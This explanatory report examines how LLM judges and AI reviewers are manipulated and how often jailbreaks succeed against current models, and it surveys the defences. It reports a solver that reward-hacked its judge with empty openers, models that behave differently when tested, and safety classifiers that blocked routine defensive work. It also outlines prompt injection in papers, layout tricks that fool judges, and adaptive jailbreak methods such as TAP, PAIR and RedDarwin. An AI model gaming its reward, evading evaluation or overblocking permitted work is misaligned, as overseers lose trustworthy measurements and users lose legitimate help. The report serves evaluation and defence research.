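The phrases had much less effect when the judge compared two texts instead of scoring one. The chance that it preferred the text with the phrase rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that strange reactions to unfamiliar input are easier to exploit when a judge has no ordinary text for comparison.

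Hwang and colleagues' results are fairly similar to those of Raina and colleagues, even though Hwang and colleagues concluded that persuasion remains effective in comparisons. Comparison weakens both kinds of attack but does not stop them. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison of 100 pairs, the consistency appeal raised the persuasive side's share of wins from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. If a tie counts as half a win, that is an increase of about three points, which is within the range that Raina and colleagues found.

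Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by their perplexity, and judged the method fairly effective. They evaluated it with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that contain an attack with the share of attacks that the detector flags. On the summaries, the best F1 scores were between 0.70 and 0.74. However, half the texts in this test contained an attack, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. Detection worked better on the conversational replies, with scores between 0.77 and 0.82.

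*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most extreme attack. It uses "null models", programs that give the same reply to every request and would get no credit from a human grader. A null model can't be steered, so it is the purest example of manipulating the evaluation.

One of the researchers' targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each of a model's replies with a reference reply. They first tried persuasive replies that stayed the same for every instruction, such as ones that praised their own accuracy and completeness. These won less than 1% of the comparisons. They then tried a fixed reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. The judge mistook parts of it for a new instruction and two empty answers, so it defaulted to whichever answer came first. A variation of the trick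 covered the case in which the two replies swapped places. The imitation reply scored 76.8%.

The researchers then added a prefix they had optimised through random search on a separate, public set of instructions. The score rose to 86.5%, while the best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

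The merely persuasive replies failed. The GPT-4 judge of 2023 was good at ignoring self-praise, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the end of the reply from the resumption of its own instructions, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. A perplexity filter missed the layout trick because a copied template looks much like normal text. Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret and publishing only paraphrases didn't help either. When the researchers optimised against paraphrased prompts and tested the result on a small Llama 3 judge with the original prompt, the null model still scored 92.1%.

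### Tests on newer judges

Researchers have since looked for edits that a person might not recognise as cheating. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) used a program called BITE to attack five judges from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini. In each round, a helper model applies one of eight style edits to an answer, such as making it longer or changing its tone, and the judge scores the new version. The program learns which edits raise that judge's scores for that sort of answer, and keeps the highest-scoring versions for further editing.

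After at most 25 rounds, scores had risen by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge. A null-model attack on the same judges raised scores by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Almost all the judges gave higher scores to longer answers and italics, but they differed on other features, so edits that had worked on one judge often failed on another. Yang and colleagues also tried a common correction that estimates how much of a score comes from features such as length and headings and subtracts that amount, but the scores hardly changed.

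Part of the rise may have little to do with the chosen edits. The program keeps the highest score it finds, and if a judge's scores vary a little between readings, the highest of 25 will tend to be partly luck. Two comparisons help show how much BITE itself added. DeepSeek-R1 initially gave a set of research papers an average score of 5.67. Repeatedly rewriting the papers for clarity and keeping the highest-scoring versions raised the average to 6.84. Random style edits raised it to 7.31, and BITE raised it to 7.63. So more than half of the increase could be achieved by rewriting a paper several times and keeping the highest-scoring version.

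Rewriting a paper for clarity is also something authors are supposed to do. Wang and colleagues point out that, in all such experiments, a change in score while the content stays fixed shows that the judge is sensitive to wording, but doesn't by itself show whether the cause was manipulation or better presentation.

The most recent test, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), used newer judges and more careful edits. It covered 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions separately. Their reviews strongly and consistently favoured the confident versions. A second pair of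 rewrites imitated native and non-native English, with much smaller effects that varied between models. *When AI reviews science* (2026) also found that AI reviewers respond to how strongly a paper asserts its claims.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a reward for confident rhetoric, but it could equally be a penalty for hedging. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones, about nine times the original rate. Hedging can also alter a claim, since "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy". On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. A reviewer who gives a weaker claim a lower score isn't necessarily making a mistake. Even so, an author who knows about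 this effect can easily gain an advantage without doing any more science.

Judges differ a good deal in how well they resist manipulation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack and found no model family robust to all of them, although the standard attacks had limited success against one judging platform, PAI-Judge.

### Choosing the questions, the rules and the runs

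People can manipulate an evaluation without any persuasive or adversarial text. In the invented maths test, the solver got 60 of 100 problems right. If its developer drops 20 of the 40 failed problems as unsuitable, the score rises from 60% to 75% (60 out of 80). The developer might have a good reason, because some benchmark problems are faulty. But in an honest check, the developer would also look for faults in the problems that the solver got right, and would drop the same problems for every competing model.

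Repeating the test and publishing only the best result has a similar effect. Suppose the solver has an independent 60% chance of getting each problem right on each run. Its score will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of ten runs will average between 67% and 68%, even though the solver hasn't changed. The same bias appears when researchers average only the successful attacks, as Hwang and colleagues did for their seven techniques. They disclosed this, but a reader who remembers only that majority claims raise scores by 1.41% will overestimate the effect on these judges as a group.

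Changing the scoring rule can matter even more. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a length-controlled score, which its developers introduced because judges tend to prefer long answers. This correction raised the first successful null model's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% because its reply was short, even though the judge's decisions were the same.

A tester must also decide whether the judge scores each answer separately or compares answers in pairs. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two methods can disagree. A judge may give one answer 5 points and another 4, yet prefer the second in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Someone who tries both methods and reports the more flattering ranking has manipulated the evaluation, even if each method is acceptable.

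A change in prompt format is harder to classify because the answer depends on which prompt changes. Li and colleagues report that the wording of a judge's prompt often influences its results. A tester who rewrites that prompt until a favourite model wins is manipulating the evaluation. Rewriting the maths questions instead is steering, because the solver reads different text and may really solve more of them. Any higher score is correct for the new format, but comparing it with the scores of rivals tested on the old format is misleading.

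An evaluation can also be distorted unintentionally. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines how changing only an answer's spelling and punctuation affects an LLM judge's decision about which side of a question the answer supports. If the judge reads a misspelled answer differently, the tested model can look more or less biased than it is.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some judges grade people's work and make decisions that affect those people. Academic conferences receive far more papers than their reviewers can comfortably read, and some reviewers let a language model write the review, often against the rules. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) notes that Agents4Science and AAAI, a large AI conference, have officially adopted AI reviewers. A few authors have responded by hiding instructions in their papers, for example in text that is invisible on the page but still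 read by a model. These instructions tell any AI reviewer to ignore its other instructions or to recommend the paper.

This is prompt injection. It steers the reviewing model, which gives a different verdict from the one it would otherwise have given, and it manipulates the paper's evaluation, because the verdict changes while the science stays the same. Like the attack on the invented maths grader, any text aimed at a judge both steers the judge and manipulates the evaluation of whatever it is judging.

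The reviewing case is more serious because the verdict can change a real decision as well as a number. A null model at the top of a leaderboard misleads the leaderboard's readers, but a weak paper that gets into a conference may take a better paper's place, and other researchers may then rely on the weak one. However, raising an AI reviewer's score in an experiment does not show that a conference would have accepted the paper. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, since human reviewers and committees may also influence the decision.

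Hidden text is easy to condemn once someone finds it. A trap for reviewers who break a ban on AI only needs to make the model include an odd word in its review, so setting a trap doesn't justify a hidden request for praise. Hidden text can also be detected by comparing the text a model extracts from a file with what a reader sees on the page. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes a detector, PhantomLint, that uses mismatches to find hidden content and then checks whether it is a prompt. Visible tactics are much harder to police. *When AI reviews science* lists several, including impressive academic phrasing, piled-up keywords and compliments, and conclusions stronger than the results support. Authors used all of these on human reviewers long before language models existed.

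### When the score trains the model

The distinction between steering a model and manipulating its evaluation is less clear when developers use a judge's scores to train the model being judged, because the model can then learn lasting behavior from the judge's errors.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a solver model that kept earning rewards during training after it had stopped solving the problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution and rewarded those it marked correct. The solver came to write only short openers that usually precede a solution, such as a statement that it would work step by step, and the judge still rewarded them. Similar near-empty answers fooled judges from several model families.

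In any single answer, the opener manipulates only the evaluation, since it contains no mathematics and still gets a good grade. Over the whole training run, though, the solver's behaviour changed greatly for the worse. No person wrote a deceptive prompt, and the solver needn't have intended anything, because training reinforced whatever the judge rewarded. The researchers then retrained judges on examples of these empty answers, and the new judges resisted them much better.

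A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it is not a clear case of either steering or evaluation manipulation, because its behaviour does change, but only while someone is measuring it.

### Finding out which one happened

When a score changes unexpectedly, the tester can't tell from the score alone whether the solver or the grader is responsible. The tester also needs the solver's answers, preferably along with those from an earlier run without interference. If people or a judge from a different model family grade both sets and find the same number of correct answers, the solver is probably unchanged and the evaluation is at fault. If the new answers are worse, something has steered the solver. In the invented example, regrading would find 60 correct answers where the score was 70, and 50 where the misleading score in the last row was 60.

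The same check applies to research on jailbreaks, where the tested model is the target and a high score means a successful attack. An attack's score can rise because the target complies more often, or because the target's replies fool the judge more often. Scores can also be too low. *ADVERSA* (2026) points out that a judge with safety training may undercount successful jailbreaks, and judges that haven't been fooled can still disagree about unclear replies. A study that optimises an attack against one judge should therefore measure the final result with a different judge.

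Responsibility also depends on whether the model or its evaluation was manipulated. If a user steers a medical chatbot away from correct advice, its developer has to consider why it was so easy to sway. If the chatbot's answers were fine but someone planted text that misled the grader, retraining the chatbot would be pointless and might make it worse. The blame then falls on whoever planted the text and, to some extent, on the people who relied on a single grader without checking it. If the published results include only selected questions or favourable runs, the blame falls on whoever selected them, since no model malfunctioned.

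Steering a model and manipulating its evaluation also call for different remedies. Testers can make a grader harder to fool by stripping hidden text and having it compare answers in both orders, and they can have people check a random sample of its decisions. They can prevent selective reporting by fixing the questions, the scoring rule and the number of runs before seeing any results. These measures don't make the solver harder to persuade, and a solver that keeps all its correct answers under pressure can still get a false score from a grader that is easily fooled.

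## How often do these attacks succeed against current models, and how serious is a success?

Jailbreaks still succeed against the leading models of 2026, but measured success rates vary widely. In July, one group tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that worked across a whole subject area. In October, another group got the same model to comply with all 50 harmful requests it tested. Both results can be correct, because the groups used different requests, gave the attacker different chances to adapt and defined success differently. A high success rate is also weak evidence of danger, since an answer that the user could easily find elsewhere does little extra harm.

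### One attack, several success rates

The simplest reason for different rates is the number of tries, since a rate per request counts any success among them. Suppose that a jailbreak has a 20% chance of getting a chatbot to call the user a jerk, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

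In practice the tries are rarely independent, because models refuse some requests much more firmly than others. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 requests:

| | Success rate with one try | Success rate with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 20% chance on each try | 20% | 89% |
| 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do | 20% | 20% |

Researchers can tell these models apart only by repeating the attack. Whether the success rate for one try or for many matters more depends on the attacker. Someone prompting the model directly can keep trying until it answers, unless the provider suspends the account, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get only one chance with each visitor's assistant.

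The choice of test requests can matter just as much. Suppose an attack gets a model to comply with 90% of mild requests, such as insults, and 1% of dangerous ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, the success rate is 45.5%. If only a tenth of the requests are mild, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 9.9%.

### Answers that only look compliant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the most cutting insult it can write, and it agrees but then only calls him "a person with opinions." The user hasn't got what he wanted, even though the chatbot didn't refuse.

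The StrongREJECT benchmark (Souly and colleagues, 2024) grades how specific and convincing each reply is, so jailbreaks that produce empty answers score low. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Souly and colleagues found many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than what a harmless prompt would get.

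Grading the quality of replies can change which attack looks best. In a hypothetical example, attack A avoids a refusal on 80% of requests, and those replies average 0.2 out of 1 for quality. Attack B avoids a refusal on 40%, and those replies average 0.9. Counting only non-refusals makes A look twice as successful as B. If refusals score zero, A averages 0.16 over all requests and B averages 0.36.

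StrongREJECT includes a set of harmful requests and a method for scoring the replies. Researchers can use the requests with a different scoring method, so a result "on StrongREJECT" doesn't always use StrongREJECT's own.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests fall into ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to cybercrime and child safety. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks and had access only to the targets' replies. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

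| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (repeated revision) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The adaptive searches, TAP and PAIR, could try many prompts for each request. With Franco's settings, a TAP search that starts from one prompt can send up to 24, and PAIR can send up to 96. TAP's 8.52% is therefore the share of requests on which it succeeded, about one in twelve, and the share of individual prompts that worked was lower. PAIR's rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 aren't strictly comparable because it covered only some of the requests, and fewer for Fable 5.

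The fixed disguises include Base64, the encoding that helped researchers get past GPT-4's safeguards in 2023. Franco made almost 47,000 attempts with these disguises on each of two models and confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Developers have evidently dealt with these older tricks, at least in their well-known forms.

Fable 5.1 looks easier to break than Fable 5, especially by persuasion. But Franco changed the attacker model between the two tests. A version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the attacks' success rates about equally, but PAP's rate rose far more than TAP's. TAP's rate on child-safety requests even fell, from 10.17% to 5.49%.

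This argument isn't entirely convincing, because PAP gets one try and no feedback. Its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer could help it much more than it helps TAP. Franco thinks the direction of the change is defensible, but not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

The models also differed in how often they replied. Across the TAP and PAP attempts, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply 91.0% of the time, Fable 5 56.1% and Fable 5.1 76.4%. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. PAP's success rates still differed widely, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and that Fable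 5's advantage against TAP comes largely from not replying.

For a defender, though, an attack that gets an empty reply has still failed, and a safety classifier may have blocked the request. The adjusted rates are also based on different sets of prompts, because the models didn't all answer the same ones.

### How much the judges matter

Franco kept every judge's vote, which makes it possible to see how the rule affects the result. These rates combine TAP and PAP:

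| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8's rate is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest. The weakest model is Opus 4.8 if one vote is enough, but Fable 5.1 if three or more judges must agree. Much of the drop in the last row comes from one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated only 20.0% of the replies as harmful, while the other four judges each rated between 58.3% and 66.5% as harmful.

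A single lenient judge can distort the result much more. During the attacks, another model scored the replies to guide the search. The panel later confirmed only 15.5% of the successes this scorer reported for PAIR against Opus 4.8. Without the panel, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. But the panel reviewed only the replies the scorer had flagged as successes, so it couldn't catch any the scorer missed.

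Franco also read a random sample of the replies to PAP that all five judges had counted against Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing but then supplied the requested content. A keyword search could easily have counted these as refusals.

### What the averages hide

The models were vulnerable to different kinds of requests. With TAP and PAP combined, attacks involving cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 1.17% against Fable 5.1 and 0.28% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded, and 27.4% succeeded on insulting or harassing speech. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded.

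Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. This is a fair conclusion if the attacker will accept any harmful output, because an attacker who tries thousands of requests will find hundreds that work. But it is too strong if the attacker has one particular goal, since each of these attacks failed on more than 90% of requests overall.

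Franco also warns that at such rates, models would regularly produce harmful outputs across millions of daily interactions. But the rates apply to deliberate attacks, which are presumably a small share of what people send, and the tests didn't include all the monitoring and filtering a company may add to its product.

### Attacks that work across a whole domain

Franco counted how many requests an attacker could get answered. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) counted universal jailbreaks, meaning single fixed attacks that succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. It used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

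The researchers combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they retested it on 24 new requests. Only attacks that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of requests.

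| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend about $58 on random attacks to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower bound of $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. These figures help compare models, but an attacker without the tools would face different costs.

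The count of zero covers only universal jailbreaks, so some attacks may still have worked on some requests. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain wouldn't count as universal, but it would be quite useful to a criminal. A random sample of 1,000 also can't rule out rare universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the sample would still contain none about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 attacks.

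The automated scoring also makes the 75% threshold harder to reach than it appears. When Timm and colleagues compared the scoring with human labels on 600 replies, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but they don't think this changes the comparison between models.

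They also left out adaptive attacks, which would have been too expensive to run at this scale. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The results show a clear difference between two weak models and two stronger ones, but not how the stronger ones would fare against an attacker who learns from refusals.

### A perfect score in ten queries

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of attacker. An AI agent revised, combined and added to 47 published attack methods, using feedback from four development models, and produced 65 new or improved methods. A coding agent then used the finished collection against other models. For each of 50 StrongREJECT requests, it could send the target model up to ten queries and change its approach after each reply.

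The new attack agent succeeded on 100% of the requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against Sol, it needed no more than four queries for any request. Three earlier automated attacks, including TAP, were also allowed ten queries per request, but on both Sol and Sonnet 5 they succeeded less often with all ten than the new agent did with its first.

A smaller test suggests that the collection of methods helped the attacks succeed. On 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same agent succeeded on 25% without the collection, 50% with the original 47 methods and 75% with the full set. A second agent, based on a different model, improved only from 30% to 50%. Each request accounts for five percentage points, so the exact gains are uncertain.

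The perfect score also needs qualification. A model that complied with 94% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of complying with all 50 in a sample. The development models included GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share weaknesses. A single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the replies on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted as a success. The researchers report that its scores agreed strongly with people's on a sample.

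Individual methods still transferred unreliably when the agent couldn't adapt them. One succeeded 96.5% of the time on the development models but only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent's advantage came partly from having many methods to choose from.

### How both results can be true

These are the main differences between the three tests:

| | Franco | Timm and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
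| Requests | 7,826 in ten categories | 360 on weapons and cyberattacks | 50 from StrongREJECT |
| Attacks | Adaptive and fixed | Fixed | Adaptive |
| What succeeds | A search or prompt, on one request | One attack, on at least 75% of a domain | Any of up to ten queries, on one request |
| Judging | Four of five models | Three automated scores, each with a threshold | One model, top score only |
| Result | TAP: 5.02% on Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or Sol | 100% on Sol |

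Requiring a single attack to work across requests could by itself produce a very large gap in success rates. If each of 50 attacks worked on only one of 50 requests, and each on a different one, an agent that always picked the right attack would score 100%, while the best single attack would score 2%.

The domains also differ. FAR.AI asked only about weapons and cyberattacks, the areas where developers have put the most effort into safeguards. StrongREJECT covers a wider range of misuse, including disinformation and harassment. The domain can greatly affect the rate. Using the same attacks and judges, Franco found a rate for Fable 5 of 0.28% on cybersecurity and 21.7% on misinformation.

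Whether an attack adapts may matter just as much. On Fable 5, the adaptive attack TAP succeeded over 100 times as often as the fixed disguises. Differences in judging probably explain less of the gap, but they make the results harder to compare. FAR.AI's scoring required a reply to contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list, while a general judge could give its top score to a reply that contained fewer.

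Researchers could find out how much each difference contributes by giving RedDarwin's agents FAR.AI's requests and scoring the replies by FAR.AI's rules. Without such a test, neither the 100% nor the zero shows whether an adaptive attacker could get help with weapons from Sol.

### Does a jailbreak make the answers worse?

A model that has to decode a cipher and play a character while answering may answer badly. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If it were large, successful attacks would be less serious, because the attacker would get poor help.

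Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They used harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, so that they could check whether the answers were correct. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Their main measure was:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

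On average, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points). More capable models lost less accuracy partly because they could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

Multiple-choice questions make such losses look smaller than they are, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Suppose a model normally scores 80% and a jailbreak lowers that score by 7.7%, to 73.8%. Its lead over guessing shrinks from 55 points to about 49, a loss of 11%.

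Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on a test that relies mostly on recall and by 21.8% on one that requires more reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, the average loss was 40%. The study's title therefore fits short questions better than long projects, and long projects may matter more to a serious attacker.

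But the average loss of capability can be misleading, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that weakens the model least. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only about 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on safety classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, which seems right even if the typical loss is larger.

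None of the 28 jailbreaks used an attacker model to reword the question, so the study doesn't cover TAP, PAIR or PAP. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues, which found losses of over 90% for attacks such as PAIR and TAP on older models. Rewording can change the question's meaning, so the answer may be correct for the new question but useless for the original. The size of the losses on current models is still unclear. Franco's judges rated harm and FAR.AI scored answers for specific content, but neither study tested whether the advice would work.

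### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for more than two weeks because of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and one other model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

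Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over "alleged national security concerns". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in how the US uses export controls.

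Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak had unblocked routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers were blocking only as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the incident down, but it names the models it used, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

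Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The Amazon technique clearly worked, so a success rate could not have settled the dispute. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious it was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own. Both ask nearly the same four questions:

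| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many different tasks does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

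Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero, whatever the other scores are. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be the same, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

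By this reasoning, the Amazon technique would presumably score zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison is right. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same help becomes available elsewhere, and jailbreaks of better-protected models then score as less severe. A low score can therefore mean either that the output is harmless or only that another company's model already provides it.

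The Forum's framework rates each of the four factors from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* explains that capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change it. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A scope of 3 means the jailbreak works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

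Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

A shared scale won't help much if the developer always decides the score. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity and set their own timetables for fixes. He leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so he also has a stake. But capability gain is the hardest factor for an outsider to assess, because the developer usually knows most about what its model can do without safeguards.

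Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so they leave out psychological manipulation and misinformation, where Franco recorded some of the highest success rates. They also wouldn't cover a prompt that always gets a chatbot to call its user a jerk, but that prompt would have no capability gain anyway, since anyone can think of an insult.

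## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Safety classifiers have some of the strongest published results against jailbreaks on dangerous subjects. They now add little computation, but they still block some legitimate requests. Developers have also made models much more resistant to prompt injection by training them against automated attackers. Neither defence is much use when a seller persuades a shopping agent to buy the wrong product, because the seller's text contains nothing forbidden. Limiting what the agent can spend or change is more useful in that case.

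### Training the model to resist

Refusal training can cover any subject and adds no computation when the model answers, but too much of it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Newer models don't always handle both harmful and harmless requests better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its replies. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning also generally makes models harder to jailbreak, though it takes extra time and computation.

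Adversarial training trains a model on attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Training on a fixed set of attacks may do little to prepare the model for new ones, so researchers have begun to train the attacker as well. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learns to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-Red might control one line of a web page that a defending model has to summarise. GPT-Red earns a reward if that line gets the defender to call its reader a jerk. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and still writing the summary, so it can't succeed by ignoring the page. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

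OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, a term that usually means attacks typed into the conversation rather than planted in a document. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered had succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, and now succeeds less than 10% of the time on Sol. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

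The 0.05% comes from scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, but Sol had trained against the same attacker. Another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red didn't test. Resistance to injections also doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks, since Ma and colleagues' agent got Sol to comply with all 50 harmful requests.

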